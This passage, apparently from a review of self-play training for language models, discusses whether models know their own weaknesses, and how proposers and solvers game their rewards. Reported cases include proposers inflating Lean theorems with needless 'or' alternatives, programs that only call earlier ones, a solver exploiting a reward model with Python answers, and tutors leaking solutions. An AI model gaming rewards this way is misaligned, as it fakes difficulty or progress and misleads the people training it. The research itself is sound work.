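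The figure of 94% also shows how much difficulty the models share. To find out whether a model knows anything beyond that, Kim and Moon removed the shared part from both its results and its predictions. For each kind of task k, let a be the model's accuracy, b the accuracy it predicted and m the average accuracy of the other models. They fitted two straight lines:

aₖ = α + β · mₖ + eₖ

bₖ = γ + δ · mₖ + uₖ

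The leftover eₖ is positive where the model does better than expected from the other models' results, and negative where it does worse. The leftover uₖ is the equivalent for the model's predictions. The partial correlation is the correlation between these two sets of leftovers. It is zero if the predictions only follow what is hard for all models or only reflect how good the model is overall.

Suppose a model gets 60% of both counting and reading questions right, while other models average 50% on counting and 80% on reading. The model is weak at reading compared with the others, even though its own two scores are equal. A proposer that shared the solver's weights might be unusually well placed to find such a weakness, if a model could detect it at all.

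The partial correlation for the open models' predictions averaged +0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to +0.28, and was above zero for only 14 of the 26 models. As a control, Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves, which gave −0.01. The interval for the difference just includes zero. These models can state little, if anything, about their particular weaknesses in advance.

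The models were also poor at predicting how their accuracy would change as a task became harder. All 27 open models underestimated how much their accuracy would fall when there were more objects to count, and 22 predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. With blurred or partly hidden images, most overestimated the fall. In every condition, the average fall among the other models was a better guide to nearly every model's actual fall than that model's own prediction.

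These predictions are about images and broad kinds of task, whereas Absolute Zero's proposer writes individual programs. A model may know more about its weaknesses in code, but Kim and Moon's results don't support the idea that a model can generally list its weaknesses just because it has them.

### Signs that appear while the model solves

The same models did reveal their particular weaknesses once they started answering. Kim and Moon gave each model five questions of each kind, without telling it whether its answers were right, and recorded the probability it assigned to each reply. For replies of several tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They computed the same partial correlation as before.

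| Signal | Average partial correlation with the model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prediction stated before solving | +0.12 |
| Confidence stated just after answering | +0.13 |
| Answer probability, five questions of each kind | +0.26 |
| Answer probability, all questions of each kind | +0.36 |
| Other models' answer probabilities on the same questions | −0.01 |

With five questions of each kind, the correlation was positive for 23 of the 26 open models. With all the questions, it was +0.78 for GPT-6 Luna and +0.49 for GPT-6.1 Terra, two proprietary models that also return token probabilities. Their stated predictions gave correlations of −0.03 and −0.45. Other models' probabilities on the same questions carried no such information, so the signal isn't just a property of the questions.

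This is the best evidence that a model holds information about its own weaknesses, but the information comes too late for a proposer, which in Absolute Zero finishes writing a problem before the solver begins. Kim and Moon also looked for it in the models' hidden states, the numbers a network computes internally as it reads, and found little before solving began. A proposer could try solving a problem while writing it, but a model's stated confidence right after answering was hardly more informative than its advance prediction. A training system could compute the answer probability and give it to the proposer, but it could just as easily give it to a proposer that is a separate model.

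Nor would this signal reveal a blind spot, since the solver shows no doubt there. It is better suited to partial weaknesses.

Self-play might still teach the model about its weaknesses over time, because the solver's results feed back into the weights. Kim and Moon put 15 of a model's past answers to each kind of question in its prompt. When the answers were marked right or wrong, the average error of the model's predictions fell from 22 to 12 points. Without the marks, it fell only to 19, so the models could hardly tell from their own answers which ones were wrong.

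They also trained three models to predict their own accuracy, using their past results as the target, and tested them on kinds of task left out of the training. Before training, the models overestimated their overall accuracy by 13 to 16 points; afterwards, their predictions were within about 2 points of the truth. But they correctly predicted which of two unfamiliar kinds of task they would do better on in only 48% to 68% of cases, while predictions based on the other models' average were correct in at least 94%. Training a model on another model's results worked about as well as training it on its own. For one of the three, GLM-4.6V-Flash, the partial correlation rose from about zero to +0.36, but it rose to +0.40 when the training data came from a model with largely opposite strengths.

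A proposer can learn from its rewards about the kinds of problem it has already written. On this evidence, though, we shouldn't expect that to help it reliably predict the solver's weaknesses it hasn't yet tested.

### The dispute over privileged access

Some researchers argue that models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information about their own behaviour that an outsider with the same evidence would lack. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the main experimental case in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to predict simple properties of its own answers, such as the second character of its reply to a given prompt. They then trained a second model on the same facts about the first, and compared how well the two predicted the first model's answers on tasks that neither had seen in training.

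Binder and colleagues found that Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8% of the time. For GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. When the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by further training, without telling it about the change, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

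They suggest that the model simulates itself, internally working out what it would reply and then reading off the property. A proposer could use this ability to try out the solver's reply without writing it down. But the models did no better than a simple guess at predicting properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama scored 74.5% and GPT-4o scored 76.5%. These limits matter because a solver usually reasons at length before it answers, and a proposer might exploit a solver's tendency to give way to hints.

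The experiment also doesn't separate the advantage of being the same model from that of being a similar one, because Binder and colleagues chose pairs of models that behave differently. If self-simulation explains the result, a near copy with slightly different weights should do almost as well. A separate proposer that started as a copy of the solver could then predict the solver's behavior nearly as well as one that shared its weights, at least until training made them diverge.

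In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. On the full test sets, probes that read the model's own hidden states were generally not reliably better than probes that read another model's. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe could predict one model's result quite well by detecting which questions the other would get right.

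Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own states now gave better predictions than the other model's states in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the advantage was small. When they added a larger model as a possible outside source, a model's own states still gave better predictions on two of the three factual datasets, by 0.015 to 0.034 on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In mathematics there was no advantage even on these questions. They suggest that factual success depends on which facts a particular model happens to have learned, while mathematical difficulty depends more on the structure of the problem.

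SQLM trains on arithmetic and algebra, where a proposer would seem to gain little from sharing weights with the solver. It is less clear whether the proposer in Absolute Zero would gain more, because that system trains on programming, which Ashuach and colleagues did not test. Even the advantage on factual questions was found with a probe that researchers trained on thousands of marked answers, which doesn't show that the model could use the same information when it writes a question.

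Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for self-prediction either. They trained models to predict how often a change to a prompt would alter a model's answer, and scored them by how much they improved on a guess based on overall frequencies. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. But when the pair was Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. Qwen scored 0.129 on its own behaviour, against 0.067 for GPT-OSS, and GPT-OSS scored 0.125 on its own, against 0.085 for Qwen. A model's general ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

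Some apparent cases of introspection have simpler explanations. In one type of experiment, researchers compute a label from a model's hidden states and test whether the model can learn to predict that label from examples. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that simple classifiers could match the models using only the input, before the network had processed it. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they no longer matched the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

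Singh and colleagues would count a model as introspecting only if it has privileged access and also represents its own states as states. They note that the self-simulation Binder and colleagues propose wouldn't meet the second condition. A proposer doesn't need to meet it, because simulation would be enough if it worked on the long solutions that self-play problems demand. The evidence so far is that it doesn't work on them.

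### Finding weaknesses by trial and error

A proposer can find weaknesses without any of these abilities. Suppose it writes one problem about nested loops, which the solver gets right 25% of the time, and one about joining strings, which the solver gets right 90% of the time. Under Absolute Zero's reward rule, with eight rollouts each, the expected rewards are 0.65 and 0.10 respectively. The loop problem gets the higher reward in about 90% of such trials. The training algorithm then makes the proposer more likely to write text like the loop problem.

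Smaller differences take more examples to detect, but even a few attempts by the solver can reveal more than the models in Kim and Moon's study could state about themselves. A proposer that was a separate model from the solver would receive the same rewards for the same problems. SPICE's proposer therefore didn't show self-knowledge by getting better at writing questions that an earlier version of the solver failed. Testing those questions on a different solver would help show whether the weaknesses were specific to SPICE's solver.

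Zeng and colleagues came closest to training a model to find where its own answers are fragile, although they didn't train a proposer and solver together. In one of their tasks, the model receives a prompt and must edit it as little as possible so that its own answer changes. They run the current model on the edited prompt to check. The task reward is

r = similarity(original prompt, edited prompt) if the answer changes, and r = 0 otherwise

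with a bonus of 0.5 for an edit in the right format. Nothing in the reward requires the new answer to be wrong. The table shows the share of edits that changed the answer in later tests on datasets left out of training.

| Model | Before training | Trained to propose edits | Trained to predict how often an edit changes its answer | Trained on all the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
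| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Training on proposing edits helped, but for two of the three models, training on predicting the edits' effect helped slightly more. Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish the task. In a sample from the start of training, GPT-OSS-20B ran out of space before it produced an edit. In a sample from the end, it changed a question about an art society's first annual exhibition into one about the second, and scored 1.45 out of a possible 1.5. The answer changed because the new question was about a different exhibition, so the edit revealed no weakness in the solver.

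They also used a separate model to do the searching. To create training data for their other tasks, they had this model propose edits meant to change the target model's answer or leave it unchanged, and tested each edit on the target. The edits often failed, so they returned them to the separate model for revision until one worked or they gave up on the example. The separate model had no access to the target's weights and learned about the target only from the test results.

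Trial and error can't reveal a weakness on a kind of problem the proposer never writes, because the proposer never earns a reward for it. This could be a bigger problem when the proposer and solver share weights. A model that rarely takes negative numbers into account when dividing may be both bad at solving such problems and unlikely to propose them. A separate proposer that tends to write different problems might find the weakness sooner, but none of the studies described here tested this.

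### When the proposer cannot answer its own problem

The source of the answer can matter more than what the proposer knows about the solver. The model in the earlier example, which gives −3 for −7 // 2 in Python, might propose that problem in Absolute Zero because it misjudges it as easy. The proposer would earn nothing, but the executor would supply the right answer, −4, and practice on the problem would make −3 less likely, even though neither the proposer nor the solver could have identified the error.

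Without an executor, the proposer would have to supply the answer. It would write −3, and the solver would get full reward for repeating the mistake, as it does under SQLM's vote.

The two arrangements also reward partial weaknesses differently. Take a problem that the model gets right with probability p, and suppose that it otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With an executor, the proposer's expected reward from n rollouts is R(p) = (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. Without one, assume that the proposer works out its answer just as the solver would. Its answer is right with probability p, and the solver then matches it with probability p. Otherwise its answer is wrong, and the solver matches it with probability 1 − p. The expected reward becomes

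p · R(p) + (1 − p) · R(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p) − p(1 − p)ⁿ − (1 − p)pⁿ

which is the same for p as for 1 − p. With eight rollouts, the values are:

| True chance that the solver is right | Expected reward with an executor | Expected reward when the proposer supplies the answer | Chance that the supplied answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.35 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
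| 75% | 0.25 | 0.35 | 25% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

With an executor, the reward for a problem the solver usually fails is clearly different from the reward for one it usually gets right. When the proposer supplies the answer, both problems earn it 0.35, so it can't learn by trial and error which is the real weakness. It would earn the most from problems on which the model is evenly split. Practice on the harder problem also becomes harmful, because three times out of four the supplied answer rewards the solver's mistake. A proposer that reasoned more carefully than the solver would do better than this calculation suggests, but it would need some advantage the solver lacked.

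A model can gain an advantage by building a problem backwards. For example, it can choose the primes 101 and 103, multiply them to get 10,403 and ask for the factors. It then has the answer without having to solve the problem. Ezra and colleagues mention two ways their models could have written questions they would fail to answer. One is factoring, and the other is to give the hash of a phrase (a scrambled code that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) and ask for a word from the phrase. None of the models came up with anything like this, and none objected that a model able to supply the answer should also be able to give it when asked.

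SPICE's proposer has a different advantage, since it can copy an answer from its document even if the model would get the question wrong from memory. Both advantages come from how the proposer produced the problem or the information it was given, so a proposer with separate weights would have them too.

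## Problems that are hard but teach nothing

A proposer can lower the solve rate without any information about the solver's particular weaknesses. It can make problems longer, add conditions that don't affect the answer, or surround a simple claim with irrelevant ones. If the solver fails more often, a learnability reward credits the proposer for those failures as it would for any others. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) recorded a drift toward such problems over a long training run and tested two ways of preventing it.

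### Self-play with a theorem prover

Bailey and colleagues trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They wanted it to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, which software had translated from school to undergraduate mathematics problems. They had removed theorems that earlier provers solved easily and ones that seemed to be false because of translation errors.

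In each round, the solver tries to prove every target eight times. For each target the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one simpler theorem that should help with it. The solver also attempts each of these exercises eight times, and Lean checks the proofs. The solver then trains on its correct proofs of the problems it solved in at most half of its attempts. The main run lasted about 200 rounds.

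Both roles started as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained for Lean. Bailey and colleagues updated the two copies separately, so their study shows how a learnability reward can affect a proposer but doesn't test the effect of sharing weights.

Lean prevents the proposer from getting reward for some kinds of bad problems. A false statement normally has no proof, so its solve rate is zero and the proposer gets no reward. A formal statement also has one exact meaning, so the ambiguity that spoiled the training pool in *Survive or Collapse* can't arise. But the proposer can still write a true and precise theorem that is needlessly hard.

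Its reward is the product of two numbers:

r = R_solve · R_guide

R_solve is Absolute Zero's reward, except that it is also zero if the solve rate is among the highest 30% in the round. The easiest exercises therefore get no reward, even when every exercise in the round is hard. R_guide is a quality score from a third copy of the model, called the Guide, which reads the target and the exercise. Such judges are now fairly common, and *CompassPlay* mentions that the usual difficulty reward can optionally be weighted by a judge's score.

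### What the proposer wrote without the Guide

To see what the Guide contributed, Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with R_solve as the only reward. After about four million generations (model outputs, their measure of computing used), the proposer began to supply many more exercises that the solver could sometimes prove. The share of exercises whose conclusion was a list of alternatives joined by "or" rose above 80% and approached 100%, compared with less than 10% of the targets. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's. With the Guide, both the share and the length stayed close to those of the targets.

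The paper shows two exercises for the same unsolved target, a theorem about side lengths. By round 195, the proposer with the Guide had written a related theorem that assumes an order among the lengths. Proving the target by cases requires such an assumption, so the exercise is practice for one part of that proof. The proposer without the Guide had written a convoluted statement with several alternatives.

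A smaller example, invented here, shows why "or" might pay so well. Suppose the solver can always prove that x² ≤ x when x is between 0 and 1. As an exercise, this earns nothing. Now suppose the proposer asks for a proof that, for the same x,

x³ > 2, or x² + 5 < x, or x² ≤ x, or x > 7

To prove a statement of this kind, it is enough to prove one of the alternatives. Only the third is true, and the solver already knows how to prove it. But if it chose an alternative at random and then tried to prove that one, it would succeed a quarter of the time. With eight rollouts, the expected reward under Absolute Zero's formula would be:

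| Number of alternatives, one of them true | Chance of success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 0.53 |

The proposer could therefore adjust the difficulty by adding or removing alternatives, without introducing new mathematics. Joining claims with "or" also helps it avoid unprovable statements, since the whole statement is true if any part is. That would fit the rise in the number of exercises that the solver could sometimes prove.

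A real prover would soon stop choosing at random and learn to dismiss claims as silly as x > 7. The proposer would then need alternatives that take more work to rule out, which may be one reason the conclusions grew longer. This is a guess, because Bailey and colleagues measured the form of the exercises and not how the solver failed on them.

They found that the proposer depends on the solver being inconsistent. When they trained the solver with a different algorithm, it gave nearly the same output on every attempt at a problem, so most solve rates moved to 0 or 1. The proposer then had little reward to learn from, and the system was projected to perform about as well as that algorithm without any exercises.

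Changing the target difficulty doesn't remove the incentive to add clutter. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) considers a reward that is highest when half the attempts succeed. It warns that a proposer trained only on this reward often writes ill-posed or unsolvable tasks to "fabricate artificial difficulty". To prevent this, it uses a filter that gives no reward for a task with an unsound specification, whatever the task's solve rate.

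### How much each remedy helped

To guard against useless exercises, Bailey and colleagues showed the proposer an unsolved target and had the Guide score the exercises it wrote. The comparison below uses their projected final solve rate for each version, which is the share of targets that the solver would eventually prove at least once.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Guide | Projected result |
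|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | yes | yes | 67.1% |
| Without the Guide | yes | no | 65.5% |
| Without targets or the Guide | no | no | no better than training on the targets alone |
| Training on the targets alone | no proposer | no | 7% lower than the full system |

The projections come from fitting a curve to the results so far:

S(C) = S₀ + (A − S₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the number of generations, S(C) is the share of targets proved after C generations, S₀ is the share at the start, and A is the level that the curve approaches. M sets the midpoint, and B sets how quickly the curve approaches A. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, A had a standard deviation of 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences smaller than that.

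The gap between the versions with and without the Guide is 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems, which is not much above that threshold. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training, including before the other proposer's exercises deteriorated at around four million generations, so the deterioration can't explain the whole gap. The deterioration also didn't stop the solver from learning, because the version without the Guide still did much better than training on the targets alone.

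Showing the proposer a target made a larger difference. Without targets, it wrote many exercises that were difficult for the solver, but they did not increase the number of targets proved. This is the clearest evidence that a proposer can find the right difficulty and still be useless. However, the prompt in that version asked for a theorem from a random area of mathematics, so some exercises may have been good practice for something other than the targets.

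The full system's advantage over training on the targets alone appears in measured results as well as in the projection. In fewer than 80 rounds, it passed the highest level projected for the simpler method. It also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the simpler method never proved, though it had twice as many generations. After 6.3 million generations, it had proved more targets than a related model with 671 billion parameters proved in four attempts at each. These figures don't measure held-out accuracy, because they count a target as solved after a single success and the solver trained on the targets as well as the exercises.

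Some evidence also suggests that the exercises worked as stepping stones. Among the last 300 targets that the solver proved, the closer it came to proving a target, the more often that target's exercise was suitable for training. We would expect this if the exercises led towards the target, but also if the solver was getting better at everything.

*GASP*, a 2026 method for coding models, similarly guides the proposer with difficult real questions, in response to the complaint that problems can be hard without being interesting or informative. Both approaches narrow what the proposer can write before the reward is applied, which may be easier than correcting for every kind of useless problem afterwards.

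### A judge that starts from the same model

The Guide rates an exercise's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, its complexity from 0 to 4, and whether it has redundant premises as 0 or 1. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the score is zero. Otherwise it is

R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of zero. A relevant exercise with a simple conclusion might have a relevance of 4, a complexity of 0 and no redundant premises, for a score of 7. If the solver proved it six times out of eight, the proposer would earn 0.25 × 7, or 1.75, provided the exercise was not among the easiest 30%. A tangle of unrelated alternatives that the solver proved twice would earn 0.75 × 0, which is nothing. With R_solve alone, the tangle would earn three times as much as the useful exercise.

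The formula penalizes clutter much more than irrelevance. A tidy theorem with a relevance of 1 still scores 4. If the solver proved it twice, the proposer would earn 3, more than for the relevant exercise that the solver proved six times. The proposer's prompt may therefore do more than the Guide to keep exercises relevant. In the main run, the Guide's average score was high from the start and stayed high while R_solve rose, so the Guide mostly prevented a decline.

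A copy of the proposer's base model could recognise clutter when asked about it, so an inability to recognise it doesn't explain why the proposer's exercises deteriorated. The proposer wrote cluttered theorems because they earned more reward. Recognising clutter also doesn't require the kind of self-knowledge that models seem to lack, since the signs are in the text of the problem.

But the model's "self-guidance" relied on people to specify what a bad exercise looks like. Bailey and colleagues ran a long trial, read the proposer's exercises, identified their flaws and wrote instructions for the Guide to mark down exercises that had them. They also had to train the Guide on 2,048 sample judgements from GPT-4.1 mini, because the base model produced a readable score only 54.7% of the time. This was meant to teach the format, but it may also have passed on some of GPT-4.1 mini's judgement.

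A judge with the same origins as the proposer may also share its errors. If both wrongly rate a lemma as useful for a target, the proposer earns a good score for it. The Guide gets no information about whether the solver improved, so nothing corrects the error. Bailey and colleagues froze the Guide after its initial training, so it couldn't change along with the proposer. They expect the hardest problems to require a Guide that learns which exercises lead to a proof. They suggest that all three roles could share weights but didn't try it, so we don't know whether updates that reward the proposer for hard problems would weaken the Guide's standards.

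### Reports from systems that share weights

Some systems in which one model plays both roles have had similar trouble. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a Llama model with three billion parameters write instructions and then respond to them. A reward model scored the responses, and the reward for writing the instructions was higher when the average score was lower. The paper gives sample instructions from three stages of training. The sample after 500 iterations was a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. After 1,000, it was a request for steps to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a scuba tank with 12 litres of air. After 1,500, it was a request for a new programming language that combined Python and Haskell, in under 1,000 characters.

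The later requests are harder mainly because they add more constraints, and the submarine request may be impossible to fulfill. Three samples are too few to establish a trend, but adding constraints looks more like writing the long Lean conclusions than like searching for the model's own mistakes.

Kuba and colleagues also report that some runs degenerated into "adversarial nonsense". In their example, the solver answered most requests in Python because one reward model gave high scores for it, so the solver was exploiting the reward model rather than being exploited by the proposer. To prevent this, they added a quality score from a frozen copy of the original model to both roles' rewards. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But on the benchmark they used, the trained model's win rate against the original was 40.6% with the quality score and 40.1% without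 it, so the benefit at that stage was small.

Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, anticipated the problem in an earlier Lean system where one model both proposed theorems and proved them. They trained the proposer on theorems that the solver had proved in at most a quarter of its attempts, after discarding the 20% of these with the shortest proofs relative to the length of the statement. We would expect a simple claim hidden among irrelevant alternatives to have a long statement and a short proof, so this filter can detect it without a judge.

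Their published examples show what a good exercise can look like. From the theorem that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1, the proposer produced

(1 + x)²ⁿ ≥ 1 + xⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1

which is harder but yields to the same technique of expanding the power. Another example started from the theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1. The proposer asked for a proof that the remainder when xⁿ − 1 is divided by x − 1 is at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the new statement is weaker than it could be, and Dong and Ma themselves call it somewhat unusual. Since a remainder is a whole number, "at most 1" is just another way of writing "0 or 1". Even a carefully filtered proposer had added a needless alternative.

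Bailey and colleagues think they saw the deterioration because they trained for longer than earlier studies. They did train for more rounds, as Dong and Ma's Lean run had only 48. But that run produced 241 million proofs, many times more than Bailey and colleagues' run. The number of times the proposer learns from its own rewards may therefore matter more than the total amount of computing.

Proposers in other shared-weight systems have made the opposite mistake and written problems that were too simple. In Wei and colleagues' bug-repair system, a plain prompt led the model to plant superficial one-line bugs that taught the solver little. They got better results by telling it to remove substantial pieces of code or undo past changes. Because this could encourage padding, they also required every file in a bug to contribute to it. Their check restores one file at a time and rejects the bug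 unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This serves roughly the same purpose as the Guide's question about redundant premises in theorems, but it runs the code instead of asking a model.

The Absolute Zero paper reports several unsuccessful experiments with the problems a model writes for itself. Zhao and colleagues tried to make the problems harder by requiring new programs to build on up to three earlier ones. The model often wrote programs that just returned the result of an earlier one, which met the requirement but made the problem no harder. They also tried rewarding the model for writing complicated code, as judged by standard software measures of complexity, but found that this wasn't particularly helpful. Rewarding programs that were unlike earlier ones made no significant difference either.

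Another of their experiments may be more relevant to the Lean results. When they favoured recent programs as examples in the proposer's prompt, they saw signs of collapse, so they returned to drawing evenly from the whole store. A proposer shown mainly its latest work may copy and amplify any oddities in it. Older programs could then help steady it, a little as the target theorems do, though Zhao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

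Jiang and colleagues score the structure of a new optimisation problem using recent problems of medium difficulty for the solver as a reference. They chose not to reward difficulty directly because a proposer could lower the solve rate just by adding variables and constraints. Their score worked better than a reward based on the solve rate.

### Hard for this solver or for any solver?

None of these reports shows a proposer finding a weakness specific to the weights it shares with the solver. In the Lean study, the proposer and solver had separate weights, and the features that spread were length and clutter, which would probably make statements harder for other provers too. The Guide could identify these features without seeing the solver's attempts. The simplest explanation is that the proposer learned by trial and error which kinds of statement lower the solve rate.

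We can't rule out that the particular alternatives in the cluttered theorems were especially confusing for this model, since the two copies started out identical. Bailey and colleagues didn't try the exercises on a different prover of similar ability, which could have shown whether the difficulty was general. Their Guide's scores wouldn't show this either, because a short, clear theorem that only this solver found difficult could get full marks, though such a theorem might be an excellent exercise.

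*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test by giving planted software bugs to a second model, a frozen "teacher". The proposer and solver started as the same model but had separate weights. In an initial study of 63 bugs, the solver failed all four attempts on 47. The teacher repaired 17 of those at least once, and the solver's results alone could not have distinguished these from the other 30.

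The teacher's successes show that another model could repair those 17 bugs, but the teacher was the stronger model, so they don't show that the solver's weaknesses were unusual. Liang and colleagues then briefly trained the solver on some of the teacher's repairs and retested it on five previously unsolved bugs. It could now repair three of them some of the time.

They used this comparison in the proposer's reward. A valid bug earns 1 if the solver always fails and the teacher succeeds in at least two of four attempts, or if the solver sometimes succeeds and the teacher does so more often. Otherwise it earns 0. Clutter that confuses both models equally should therefore seldom earn the reward. By our calculation, if both models had a one-in-four chance of repairing a bug and made four attempts each, the proposer would earn the reward about 20% of the time, through luck. If the teacher's chance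 were three in four and the solver's stayed the same, the proposer would earn it 87% of the time.

After training, the solver resolved 31.7% of a set of real software problems, up from 27.7%. It reached 29.9% when it learned from the same teacher's repairs but the proposer received the usual solve-rate reward. The two versions also used different bugs for the solver's reinforcement learning, so the new reward may not account for the whole difference.

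## Rewarding the proposer for improving the solver

The frozen teacher in SWE-growth helps guess which problems the solver could learn from. A more direct method is to measure what the solver learns and reward the proposer for it. The measurement needs care, because a proposer can raise the solver's test score without making the solver more capable.

### A higher score or a better solver

The difference is easy to see in tutoring. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) trained language models to tutor a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in mathematics. An earlier system had retested the student on the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so the easiest way for the tutor to earn a high reward was to state the answer. This raised the student's score but left the student no better prepared for the next problem.

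Macina and colleagues changed the test. After the conversation, the student attempts a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. It can see what it wrote itself, but not what the tutor wrote. If p₀ is its success rate on the new version without tutoring and p₁ its success rate afterwards, the basic reward for an improvement is

gain = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

A student that goes from 25% to 55% has made 40% of the improvement open to it, so the gain is 0.4.

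This test removed the reward for telling the student the answer, but it didn't stop the tutor from telling it. A tutor trained with no further rule gave away the solution in 61% of conversations and achieved the same gain. Macina and colleagues explain that training doesn't remove a behaviour that leaves the reward unchanged, so they added a penalty for any conversation in which a judging model found that the tutor had given away the solution or made a false statement.

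In self-play, a proposer could raise the solver's score by writing easy problems or problems whose text contains the answer. Some of the comments and variables in Absolute Zero's programs contained the answer. To reward ability, a system has to test the solver on problems the proposer didn't write. The improvement should also be in the solver's weights. In the tutoring study, the student's weights never changed, so only the notes in its context improved.

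### SOAR: train a copy and measure the gain

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, put such a reward into a system called SOAR. Its proposer and solver start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and have separate weights. The goal is to improve the solver on problems so hard that it almost never gets a right answer to learn from. To find such problems, Sundaram and colleagues had the model make 128 attempts at each of a set of competition problems and kept the ones it never solved: 719 from MATH, 1,428 from HARP and 316 from OlympiadBench. They used half of each collection's remaining problems for training and half for testing.

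At each step, the proposer writes 256 problems with answers, which SOAR divides into four sets of 64. The prompt lists topics such as algebra and geometry but contains none of the hard problems. A copy of the solver trains on one set for ten short steps, and SOAR tests it on 64 hard problems from the training half. The reward for the set is

R(X) = Acc(θ′, Q) − Acc(θ, Q)

where X is the set, Q the hard problems, θ the solver's weights before this training and θ′ its weights afterwards. Acc is the fraction of Q that the solver answers correctly. Short training runs are noisy, so SOAR repeats each one four times and averages the results. One update of the proposer therefore takes 16 training runs of the solver. Every problem in a set gets the same reward, and SOAR then normally discards the trained copies.

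If the solver were always reset to its starting point, the proposer would only learn which problems help a solver at that point. SOAR therefore replaces the solver when the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01. The new solver is one of the copies trained on the best set of problems, and SOAR stores that set. The threshold is low, since one more right answer out of 64 adds about 0.016 to the reward. In one run on HARP, the reward rose until SOAR replaced the solver at around step 27. It then fell, because the same kinds of problem no longer helped as much, and rose again until a second replacement at around step 86.

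Sundaram and colleagues tested the problems by training new solvers on both them and the hard training problems. The table gives the percentage of held-out hard problems that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Plus 128 problems from a proposer with a learnability reward | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
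| Plus 128 problems from SOAR's trained proposer | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 or 11.1 |
| Plus the problems SOAR stored during training | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6 or 12.0 |
| Plus 128 existing MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

The untrained model scores above zero because it can fail a problem 128 times and still have some chance of solving it. The first OlympiadBench figure comes from SOAR runs rewarded on MATH, and the second from runs rewarded on HARP.

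With SOAR's problems, the solver scored roughly twice as high as it did after training on the hard MATH problems alone. Giving the simpler method four times as many attempts per problem raised its score only to 12.4%, so extra sampling doesn't account for the difference. The solver hadn't seen the test problems, and OlympiadBench played no part in the reward, so the solver's ability improved, though only slightly in absolute terms. With one attempt per problem, it got 1.7% of the MATH set right, up from 0.5%.

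The comparison with a learnability reward, Absolute Zero's averaged over each set of 64, is less decisive. SOAR's proposer did better on MATH and HARP with the same number of problems, but the version rewarded on MATH did no better on OlympiadBench. Results also varied widely among the three proposers trained with the learnability reward. One wrote problems that produced little or no progress on any collection, while at least one of the other two was very effective. Sundaram and colleagues attribute the weaker results to repetition. The learnability problems scored 10.8 on a measure of how many distinct ideas a set contains, compared with 34.9 for the untrained proposer's and 32 to 35 for SOAR's.

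This experiment also had no executor to check answers, so a low solve rate could mean that the proposer's own answer was wrong. The results are therefore evidence against learnability rewards with unchecked answers, but weaker evidence about Absolute Zero's version.

SOAR's proposer often wrote wrong answers too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 32.8% of its stored problems had a correct answer, compared with 55.5% of the learnability proposer's. In one problem, a tarp for a garden of 15 by 8 metres costs 10.50 per square metre, and the solver must find the least Tom can pay if he buys more than one. The proposer's answer is 1,260, which is the price of a single tarp. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a solver is stuck, a clear and varied set of questions matters more than correct answers. The reward also gives some protection against wrong answers, because a set whose errors made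 the solver worse at the hard problems would get a lower reward.

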